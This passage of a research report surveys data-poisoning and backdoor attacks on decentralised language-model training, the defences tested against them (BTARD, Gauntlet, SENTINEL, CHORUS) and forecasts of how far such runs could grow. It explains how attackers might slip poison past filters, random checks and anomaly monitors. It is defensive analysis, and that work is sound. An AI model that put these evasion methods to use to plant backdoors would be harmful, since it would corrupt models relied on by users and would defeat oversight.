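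Graf and colleagues studied website comments, which need no purchases or special timing. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

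or 0.13%. At this rate an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. The team simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites, so websites' own defences against bots could make it harder. The estimate also depends on one set of filters.

Centralised developers face the same danger when they train on web text. An open run differs mainly in how much information about it is public. Covenant-72B took almost all its text from DCLM, a public web corpus whose makers disclose their sources and filtering tools, and Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use such information to get past the filters. However, once the hashes of a finished corpus are public, later changes to the web cannot affect it, and outside researchers can search it for poison.

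Poisoned examples are hard to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed most of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that work on the data. It covers six such defences, including versions for a defender who knows the exact attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its filter for image-and-text data suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test set-ups without information about how much poison was present, though attackers who adapt to the filter remain a problem.

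A filter also has to remove nearly all the poisoned documents if a few hundred are enough for an attack to work. If an attacker plants 10,000, the filter would need to remove more than 97.5% to leave fewer than 250. Graf and colleagues suggest removing user comments before training, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. The organisers of an open run could take these steps once for all peers, but the steps would not affect text that a peer adds on its own machine.

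## Tests of ways to check contributors' work

The most direct way to check a peer's update is to repeat the training that should have produced it and compare the results. This takes as much compute as the original training, and two machines that both do the work correctly may get different results because of how chips round numbers. Live runs have therefore relied on signals that take less compute, such as an update's effect on the loss.

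### Repeating a peer's training

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sets out a basic form of this check. The trainer keeps a log of its data, settings and regular checkpoints. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and accepts the logged weights if its own result is close enough to them. To save work, the verifier repeats only a few intervals, starting with those in which the weights changed most.

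The verifier cannot insist on an exact match because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A graphics chip divides a long sum among many parallel units, and different chips divide it differently, so their results differ slightly. The verifier has to permit a difference larger than this error, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains, and an attacker can exploit that margin. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several checkpoints can fall within the margin. An attacker who knows that the verifier checks the largest changes first can also keep the dishonest changes small.

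Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, remove the margin altogether. Their software library, RepOps, fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different chips produce identical results down to the last bit. Two or more peers then do the same training, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the dispute. The peers first send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the earliest one that differs. They repeat that stretch of training with more closely spaced checkpoints until the dispute concerns a single step, then compare hashes of each operation within the step. The referee recomputes only the first operation on which they disagree. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the peers have to repeat

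1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

or about 5% of the training.

Verde gives the right answer if at least one of the peers doing the task is honest. If they all collude, they report the same false result, so there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. If an attacker owns 30% of the peers and the organisers assign each task to a random pair, both peers will belong to the attacker about 9% of the time.

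The method also halves the training a run gets from its hardware, because it does everything twice, and RepOps slows the work further. Training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 chip and 374% longer on the older T4. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one chip per machine, whereas each peer in Covenant-72B spread the model over eight chips. The experiments in *Verde* measured these slowdowns but did not include attacks.

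A cryptographic check requires no second peer. The trainer produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly. According to Arun and colleagues, producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, and proving a single training step of a network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

The newest scheme, *Training Witnesses*, needs much less computation. The trainer records a fingerprint of the weights after every step, and a checker replays a random share of the steps. The fingerprint is a random projection of the weights, so an attacker cannot easily hide a change by confining it to a few weights. Recording the fingerprints slowed training by at most 19% for a model with two billion parameters. However, the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the trainer's machine, and assumes that the trainer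 cannot forge or alter it. This is a strong assumption in a volunteer run, where an attacker has full control of the machine and plenty of time.

### How often to check

Random checks reduce the cost of repetition. Suppose the organisers repeat a random share p of each peer's rounds, the peer cannot predict which ones, and every repeat of a dishonest round exposes the cheating. A peer that cheats in k rounds then escapes with probability

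(1 − p)ᵏ

| Dishonest rounds | Chance of escape if organisers check 1% of rounds | 5% of rounds | 20% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 45 | 64% | 10% | 0.004% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.0003% | Practically zero |

Random checks are therefore much better at catching long attacks than short ones. Suppose a peer in Covenant-72B had a 5% chance of being checked each round. If it had spread 250 poisoned documents over 250 rounds, the checks would almost certainly have exposed it. If it had put all 250 into one round, it would have had a 95% chance of escape, and the documents would have made up only about 4% of its text for that round. Poisoned documents might work less well when concentrated in one round, but the peer could have fit thousands into it.

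Dividing the cheating among several accounts does not change the chance that all of it goes undetected. Five accounts that cheat once each will all avoid detection 77% of the time, the same as one account that cheats five times. But if a check succeeds, the attacker loses one account and still has the others in the run.

Repeating a peer's work can also take too long to keep a bad update out of the model. A validator with the same hardware as a Covenant-72B peer would need 20 minutes to repeat one round. Unless the whole run waited, the other peers would average a bad update into the model before the check finished. The organisers would then have to return to an earlier checkpoint or hope that honest training repaired the damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues similarly reject random checks for pipelines because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps.

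### Random checks and bans

Gorbunov and colleagues combined random checks with robust averaging in a protocol called BTARD, short for Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce ("all-reduce" is the usual name for the exchange in which peers average their gradients). Each training step has five parts:

1. Every peer computes a gradient on a batch that a public random number determines, and broadcasts a hash of the result.
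2. The peers cut their gradients into sections, and each peer combines one section from everybody using centred clipping, which limits how far any one gradient can pull the result.
3. The peers test one another's combining. They draw a random direction, and each broadcasts how strongly its clipped gradient pulls that way. If a section is correct, these numbers add up to zero.
4. A random draw that no peer can control selects some peers as validators. Each validator repeats another peer's gradient computation instead of doing its own next one.
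5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the disputed computation and ban whichever of the two peers was wrong.

A dishonest peer could also disrupt the run by refusing to send data to another peer, who cannot prove the refusal to the others. BTARD therefore lets any peer demand another's removal, but the peer making the demand must leave too. Each demand removes at least one dishonest peer. If seven of 16 peers are dishonest and one of them uses this rule against an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are dishonest, a slightly smaller share.

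BTARD does not require any particular peer to be trustworthy, but more than half of the peers must be honest, and all must be able to read the full dataset. Comparing hashes also requires gradients that match to the last bit. The language-model experiments with 16 peers used only T4 chips, so they did not test whether the protocol would work on the mixed hardware of a volunteer run.

The first tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Seven of the 16 peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The tests covered six attacks, including reversed gradients, out-of-date gradients, gradients computed from wrong labels, and the small coordinated shifts that Baruch and colleagues had used against robust averaging.

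With strong clipping, one validator was enough against every attack except the small shifts. Those required two validators, which used an eighth of the run's computing power. The honest peers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps, and accuracy quickly returned to its earlier level. Most of the attacks defeated the other defences in the comparison, including the coordinate-wise median and centred clipping without bans. When the attackers cheated only every tenth step, they stayed in the run about ten times as long but did less damage at any one time. Without any attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%.

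The second set of tests pretrained ALBERT-large, a language model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles. Again, seven of the 16 machines were malicious and there was one validator per step. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. The researchers then ran the two most effective attacks once each with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators. They concluded that BTARD still worked at this scale. The clipping calculation took less than 4% of each step's time, even during an attack.

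These are strong results for runs in which almost half the peers are hostile. But ALBERT-large, whose layers share weights, has only about 18 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than Covenant-72B. The language-model tests also did not include the small coordinated shifts, the hardest attack in the image tests, because the attackers would have needed an extra exchange among themselves at every step. All the attacks aimed to disrupt training rather than plant a backdoor. BTARD relies on later training to repair the damage done before a ban, and this may not remove a backdoor.

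### Scoring updates by their effect

Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, tries to measure whether an update is useful instead of repeating the work. The 2025 paper on the system, by Lidin and colleagues, describes a test run with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator applies a small fraction β of a peer's update Δ to the current weights θ and measures how much the loss L falls on a random sample of text:

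score = L(θ) − L(θ − β·Δ)

This requires only forward passes on a few batches, so it needs far less compute than repeating the training. The scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a peer whose behavior doesn't change. The validator therefore uses only the order of the peers in each comparison, and updates a running rating with OpenSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games. The validator then multiplies this rating by μ, the running result of the test that compares assigned with unassigned text, and selects the peers with the highest products.

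The validator fully scored only five peers per round in this run, but each average combined updates from the best 15, so at least ten of those updates entered the model without being fully scored that round. Quick checks did test whether they had arrived on time, had the right format, and came from a copy of the model no more than about three updates out of step. Each failure cuts the peer's μ by a quarter, so five in a row leave 24% of it. None of the quick checks tests what an update would do to the model. A peer could build up a good rating honestly and then send a bad update, with at most a one-in-three chance of being fully scored that round.

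Gauntlet limits the harm from a single bad submission by controlling the size of updates. The 1.2-billion-parameter run scaled all updates to the same length, then kept only the sign of each combined value. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues rescaled updates relative to their median length so that one enormous update could not dominate the average. Both methods prevent a peer from enlarging its update the way Bagdasaryan and colleagues did in 2018, but they don't restrict the update's direction, so an attacker can still move the model slightly in the same direction every round.

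All of this depends on an honest validator. Gauntlet's design allows for several validators, and the blockchain combines their scores. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit of tokens chose which peers' updates to use and supplied the official checkpoints. Anyone who controlled that validator could have selected their own peers' updates.

The published experiments test Gauntlet mainly as a way to reward good work. In a simulation, Lidin and colleagues compared an ordinary peer with one that trained on twice as much text and one whose copy of the model was three rounds behind. The peer that trained on more text soon had the highest rating, and the outdated one had the lowest. None of the peers was trying to deceive the validator. The paper also mentions that giving all updates the same length greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine peers, but provides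 no figures.

No published study appears to have deliberately attacked Gauntlet at any model size, including that of its largest run, Covenant-72B (72.7 billion parameters). That run was open to anyone with the hardware for about three months and still produced a competent model, so Gauntlet evidently kept out, or at least diluted, any crude sabotage. But nobody knows how many attackers took part, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the run. An informative experiment would plant known attackers among the peers. They would train properly on their assigned text while adding a backdoor, and might well earn good scores.

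### Making new identities costly

Bans and low ratings are much less effective if an attacker can open another account. Gorbunov and colleagues propose requiring new peers to do work before they are admitted. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but the run excludes them from the average until randomly chosen validators have approved T of them. The attempt fails if even one result is missing or false.

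The aim is to make an attacker's influence depend on its hardware and not on its number of accounts. Suppose the attacker has one machine and two accounts, and does honest work for the first account in a share p of the steps and for the second in the rest. The expected number of accounts that gain admission is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

With T = 10 and the work divided equally, this value is 0.002. If the machine works for only one account, the value is 1. An attacker therefore does best by giving each account a full machine, as an honest peer would.

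In the BTARD experiments, a trial period of 10% of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the slowest recovery from an attack. In Covenant-72B, a trial of 10% of the training time would have lasted about nine days and cost around $11,000 per account at the rental price given earlier. An attacker who wanted nine of the 17 places in an average would have paid nearly $100,000, which would deter vandals but not a well-funded organisation. The cost could be slightly lower, because dishonest validators can approve one another without doing the work and use the time saved to support more accounts. A banned attacker can also return by completing another trial. Gorbunov and colleagues support the scheme with calculations and describe it as a heuristic, so its value against real attackers is uncertain.

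A training run could also require peers to put down a deposit, or stake, that they lose if caught cheating, as Bittensor does with its validators. A peer motivated by profit would then cheat only if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss. With a 5% check, an attack lasting five rounds has a 23% chance of discovery, so the deposit would have to be more than four times the attacker's potential gain to deter it. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a widely used model might be willing to lose the deposit. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a working system of rewards and confiscated deposits for decentralised training, but the system has not yet faced adversarial participants on a public network.

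Gauntlet discourages multiple accounts through its payments. A peer's reward is proportional to the square of its score above the lowest score. If someone divides their hardware between two accounts and each earns half the score, the total reward falls to

2 × (1/2)² = 1/2

This gives an honest contributor a good reason to run one strong peer. It works less well against an attacker, because a selected update's score affects its reward but not its influence on the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, all 15 selected updates had equal weight in the average, so two selected accounts had twice the influence of one. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists rewards that resist manipulation and take few resources to enforce among the field's open problems.

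### Watching the messages in a pipeline

Dolatabadi and colleagues, at Pluralis, designed SENTINEL to detect tampering between the stages of a pipeline. All messages pass through trusted machines called verifiers, which don't need powerful chips because they never repeat the training. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations:

new m = β · (old m) + (1 − β) · (average of the peers' current activations)

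The verifier keeps a similar running average for the gradients. It then compares each peer's message with the running average using four measures of distance, including the share of values with the opposite sign, and flags a peer whose distance falls well outside the recent range. It bans a peer after five flags, cancels one flag after 100 clean steps, and immediately bans a peer whose distance is 100 times over the limit. After flagging a peer, it also alerts the verifiers further along the pipeline so that they don't flag honest peers who received the corrupted data.

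This design needs more trust than BTARD. The organisers must run the verifiers, and honest machines must hold the first and last stages and make up more than half of the peers in every other stage. Everyone must also be honest at the start of training, so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like. In the experiments, this period lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the run. Pluralis-8B met some of these conditions, since Pluralis owned the first and last stages and trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps.

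Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 128 workers split into 16 stages of eight. Two workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at any one time. The table shows some of the results.

| What the attackers sent | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL | Share of attackers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
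| No attack | 3.82 | 3.82 | None present |
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations with noise of normal size | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Activations with all signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients of one | 10.63 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients with noise of normal size | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
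| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL stopped the most destructive attacks and kept the loss near 3.83 in most tests, but it missed every attack that only changed the signs of gradients. The attacks it missed raised perplexity by about 8% to 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this effect limited, which is fair compared with a loss of 11.76. However, a saboteur who only wanted to slow a run down could keep up such an attack for the whole run.

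An attacker who knows the method could also try to imitate normal messages. In another test, the attackers kept their own running averages and used them to disguise a steady drift towards a chosen target. SENTINEL still banned all of them, because they could observe only part of the data behind the verifier's average. However, it began to ban many more honest workers when more than about 60% of the malicious workers attacked at the same time.

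The largest test used a model with about four billion parameters and 176 workers, some of whom carried out a mixture of activation attacks. SENTINEL identified 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the workers it banned were malicious. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. In another test, with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL missed every attacker that added random noise to its activations. It banned all those that sent old activations, but more than 60% of the workers it banned in that test were honest. The researchers did little to retune the settings for these larger experiments, so better results may be possible.

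The four-billion-parameter model was also very early in training. It trained for 5,000 steps of 96 sequences each, or about 490 million tokens if the sequences were as long as in the main experiments. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 80 billion tokens. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks late in a run.

Random assignment of workers could break the assumption that every stage has an honest majority. The main experiments placed exactly two attackers in each group of eight. If organisers assigned the same total number of attackers to stages at random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority about 91% of the time. By Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula, a 16-stage pipeline with 25% attackers would need about 47 workers in each stage to have a 95% chance of an honest majority in every stage. Pluralis-8B had a dozen or more machines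 in each middle stage, but it had only seven stages, five of them open to outsiders.

SENTINEL's tests cover attacks that interrupt training, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors as a separate danger. In the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, the attacker changed its own layers in small steps, so its messages would have drifted slowly. A running average adapts to slow drift, and it has to, because honest activations also change as the model learns. Whether SENTINEL would flag that attacker is unknown, but a fairly small experiment could settle it.

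### Looking for backdoors directly

A defence called CHORUS does test for hidden behaviour. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that fine-tune a shared model on private data without a central server. Each participant trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, then exchanges it with its neighbours and averages the ones it accepts. The main experiments had 16 participants with three neighbours each. One participant was an attacker that trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

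The backdoor spread to participants that had never trained on a poisoned example. In one set of tests, its effect on them was almost zero for about 12 rounds, then grew until the worst-affected honest participant refused 78% of requests containing the trigger. Organisers who tested a model only in the early rounds would have missed the backdoor.

CHORUS gives each adapter two tests. In the first, the receiver writes a prompt with an example in which a request containing an odd word, such as "Placid", is refused, then makes a new request containing the same word. An adapter with a refusal backdoor is much more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. All the neighbours who received the adapter share their scores and reject it if most of them see refusals on more than a quarter of their prompts.

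The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The receivers collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. They compare this increase with the increase in their own model:

ratio = (increase in the sender's model) / (increase in the receiver's model)

A model that has memorised the phrase already gives it a high probability, so the example makes little difference and the ratio is close to zero. An ordinary model responds to the example much as the receiver's own model does, so its ratio is near one. The receiver rejects a model if its ratio is low.

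Biswas and colleagues ran CHORUS on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and two collections of instructions. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 48% to 63% of triggered requests to the attacker's neighbours. CHORUS reduced this to at most 2.2%, roughly the rate at which clean models refuse such requests. With both tests, it rejected every backdoored adapter and at most 4.7% of the honest ones. In one setting, either test alone missed about 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters. The main drawback is that the extra text generation made the whole process take three to four times as long.

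CHORUS shows that participants can find a backdoor without knowing its trigger, provided they know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. Both tests search for refusals, so they would probably miss a backdoor that runs an attacker's program, or the backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues, which made a model comply with requests it should have refused. More than half of each participant's neighbours must also be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have only one attacker among them.

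The method would be hard to transfer to pretraining. It relies on the model's ability to follow examples in a prompt, which a model with random weights does not have. In a run like Covenant-72B, the validator would also have to find the behaviour in a single update. An attacker who builds up a backdoor over hundreds of rounds might never send an update that shows it strongly enough to detect. Organisers could more easily run such tests on the combined model at regular intervals, but they would then learn only that someone had planted a backdoor, not who.

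### The largest model in each attack test

Only CHORUS has been tested against a deliberate attack on a model with more than four billion parameters, and that test involved fine-tuning small adapters. The largest model in the pretraining tests was about one-eighteenth the size of Covenant-72B.

| Defence | Largest model in a deliberate attack test | Attackers' aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | ALBERT-large, about 18 million parameters, pretraining | Disrupt training | Recovery with almost half the peers malicious |
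| SENTINEL | 4 billion parameters, first 5,000 steps of pretraining | Disrupt training | 69% of attackers identified, loss up by 0.05 |
| CHORUS | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Plant a refusal backdoor | Success among neighbours cut from at least 60% to at most 2.2% |
| Verde | None, with cost measurements up to 8 billion parameters | None tested | Resistance to attack untested |
| Gauntlet | None, despite live use at 72.7 billion parameters | None tested | Detection rate unknown |

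## Estimates of how large volunteer training could grow

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run. The worry that open runs could escape oversight depends on whether that gap closes. In December 2025, Epoch AI published a detailed projection based on past growth and on how much computing power such projects might gather.

### The growth trend

Epoch AI found that the training compute of decentralised projects had increased about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20-fold a year. Compute at the frontier, meaning the largest models of the leading companies, was growing about fivefold a year. Decentralised runs were therefore gaining on the frontier by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. If the frontier is G times ahead, they would catch up after

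t = ln G / ln 4 years

Epoch AI puts the gap at about 1,000 times and the time to close it at five and a half years, although the formula gives 5.0 years for a gap of exactly 1,000 times. The longer time fits a comparison of Consilience, at 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That gap is about 1,700 times, and the two trends would cross in mid-2031.

The date depends heavily on how one measures the trend. A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20-fold a year if it took about four and a half years but 14-fold a year if it took five, and the lower rate would delay the crossing by more than a year and a half. The early projects were also tiny, and growing from a few graphics cards to a few hundred is much easier than growing from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand. Epoch AI also counted runs limited to approved participants, such as INTELLECT-1, so runs open to strangers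 could grow more slowly.

### How much computing power a network could gather

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main limit. It estimates that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's organisers train a model eight times larger over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so this would mean 8 × 8 = 64 times the compute. Sending updates while training continues could double the model's size again, for another factor of four:

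6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Nobody has combined all these methods at that scale, but Epoch AI considers finding the chips harder. It used three reference points to estimate how many chips a network could attract.

One yardstick is the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centre had the equivalent of about 300,000, or less than 2%. Epoch AI separately estimates that the five best-funded frontier developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute. The remaining chips may be busy with other work, and Epoch AI does not estimate how many are idle.

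Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, reached a peak speed of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and other frontier models of its generation. This estimate is generous, because the peak was temporary and the calculation assumes that training would use the full speed. With the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for data centres, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

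The last comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of roughly one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin machines cannot train language models, so participants could not lend this equipment for training. The comparison only indicates how much people will invest when a network pays them.

From the Folding@home and Bitcoin figures, Epoch AI concluded that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer training runs, could train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It suggested that this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate of 20-fold a year. That estimate holds only if the limits also rise about fivefold a year, as frontier compute does. If the limits stayed fixed, a 50-fold increase would take only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase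 2.8 years.

Decentralised runs would have to grow about 14-million-fold to catch the frontier in five and a half years, far more than even the Bitcoin figure allows today. Epoch AI's own numbers therefore appear to support its conclusion that decentralised runs will not reach the frontier this decade.

Chip supply is another constraint. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, their share of that capacity would increase about tenfold by the crossing date. The largest site has 2% of the world's capacity, so a decentralised run would then need nearly a fifth of the world's AI chips to match a frontier run.

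### The efficiency lost as replicas multiply

More peers also make each operation less useful. If the 1.5-fold penalty that Epoch AI estimated for going from one DiLoCo worker to eight recurs with every further eightfold increase, a run with M full copies of the model, or replicas, needs

1.5^(log₈ M) ≈ M^0.195

times the compute of a centralised run. This is about 1.7 for 17 replicas, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. A run with 10,000 replicas and as much compute as Grok 4 would therefore produce a model about as good as a centralised run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

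One reason for the loss is that replicas train on different text, so their updates point in different directions. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the replicas' updates were close to perpendicular for much of training. The average of two perpendicular updates of equal length is 71% as long as either, and the average of 16 is 25% as long. Some of what cancels is noise, so the loss of useful progress is smaller than the reduction in length.

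Large batches are another problem. If 10,000 peers each used Covenant-72B's batch size, together they would process 3.9 billion tokens at every local step. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that returns fall sharply at a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, even for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens. Peers could use smaller batches, but then each would do less work between exchanges or have to take more local steps.

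The extrapolation could also be too pessimistic for large models. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), training with two or more replicas gave a higher loss than ordinary data parallelism at most model sizes, but two replicas gave a lower loss above several billion parameters. The researchers confirmed this with models of four and ten billion parameters. However, this result is for two replicas, which is far fewer than 10,000.

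The penalty depends on the number of replicas, not chips, so a run could reduce it by accepting only peers with large clusters, but that would exclude most volunteers. Pipeline parallelism lets small machines share one replica, but Avraham and colleagues note that extra stages add round trips for each piece of text and that their averaging method limits the number of copies of each stage.

### The forecast against events in 2026

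If the largest decentralised training run had grown 20-fold a year since Consilience, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already training when Epoch AI published its forecast, used a twelfth of that. Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B came later and were much smaller. The trend depends on a few large runs, so one new run could restore it, but the known runs of 2026 are well below it.

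The amount of compute used to train frontier models is also uncertain, because companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI's summary of its research still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

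| Training run or yardstick | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 20-fold annual growth from Consilience, to December 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 210 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 |
| AI data centre for the price of Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,000 |

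One of Epoch AI's figures made decentralised networks look closer to the frontier than they were. It put the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed the network would have finished Covenant-72B in six days, but the run took about 91. Its average speed was therefore about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, some 5,000 times slower than the same data centre. The higher figure may be the chips' theoretical maximum.

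### The dispute over who would supply the chips

The most optimistic forecasts come from people with a financial interest in decentralised training. Long (2024), who founded Pluralis, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that a network could assemble far more computing power than any single company. Long concedes that Folding@home's peak computing power was about a hundredth of what Meta planned to buy in one year, but bases the argument on networks that pay their participants. Bitcoin miners, for example, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's 350,000 new chips.

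Gensyn, a company building a decentralised training network, makes the same case in *GPT@home*. It argues that volunteer projects are limited in size because donors have to bear all the costs. It also points to the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which at its peak ran on several million graphics cards and used nearly half as much electricity as Bitcoin. Ethereum is a better precedent than Bitcoin because graphics cards can train models.

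But electricity use is a misleading measure of what such a network could afford, because an AI cluster costs much more per gigawatt than Bitcoin's equipment. Bitcoin has about $30 billion of equipment, or about $2 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's plan for a ten-gigawatt AI cluster would cost about $240 billion for computers and buildings, or $24 billion per gigawatt. An AI network that used as much power as Bitcoin would therefore cost around $400 billion. Gensyn also expects frontier runs to need about 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the entire world stock in Epoch AI's forecast.

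Investors make similar claims to the companies. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralised training as a third competitor that is closing the gap faster than the US or China. Brukhman runs CoinFund, a blockchain investment firm that has announced an investment in Pluralis. According to Live Bitcoin News, Brukhman thinks the world already has enough ordinary graphics cards and that the obstacle is algorithms.

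Epoch AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and the Covenant-72B training run supports it. Slow connections hardly delayed that run, but it attracted fewer peers than Lidin and colleagues had planned for. Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places, which supports the optimists' view, though it needed only about 60 outside machines at once.

Sceptics argue that anyone with enough money for a frontier run would build data centres instead. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt plan, a company would link 23 of its own sites with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the construction cost, so a company that can afford the chips has little reason to rely on slower internet connections. Epoch AI still expects companies to build large single campuses first, because they are simpler to run.

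This argument is strong for the leading companies but applies less to people who already own spare chips, or to a group that wants to avoid the attention a large site attracts. Such groups would still have to find the money or persuade many owners to join.

### Money, hardware prices and falling compute needs

Renting Covenant-72B's average of 24.4 active peers at about $50 an hour each would have cost about $2.7 million over the run. A run as large as Grok 4's would cost around $2.8 billion at the same price per operation. If it used 10,000 replicas and had to match a centralised model of that size, the sixfold penalty would raise the cost to about $17 billion. By comparison, Fortune (2025) described investors' $7.6 million in Pluralis as a long-shot bet.

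Token rewards can cover such costs only while people value the tokens. Avraham and colleagues propose the model's earnings as another source of income. Because no participant in their system holds the whole model, the contributors could keep control of it and share those earnings. No run so far has shown that a model can repay its training cost this way.

A rich donor can also provide more computing power than volunteers do. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an openly documented run on computing power donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, without using any volunteers' machines.

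A large company could change the economics of volunteer training by recruiting home computers itself. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent on using idle gaming PCs and possibly rewarding their owners. Microsoft may not turn the patent into a product, and other buyers may compete for the same machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, start-ups already want to rent gaming PCs to run trained models, but this has not been proven profitable.

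Cheaper hardware will help, but probably not enough to close the gap. Gensyn expects the price of computation to fall by 80% to 90% by the end of the decade, so the same money would buy five to ten times more compute. The rest of a thousandfold increase would have to come from higher spending. Cheaper chips also help the leading companies, so they do little to help volunteer training catch up.

Falling compute needs matter more if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as a model that could help with a serious cyberattack. Suppose that reaching a certain ability takes G times the compute of today's largest decentralised run. If these runs grow by a factor g each year and the compute needed falls by a factor r, they reach that ability after

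t = ln G / ln(g · r) years

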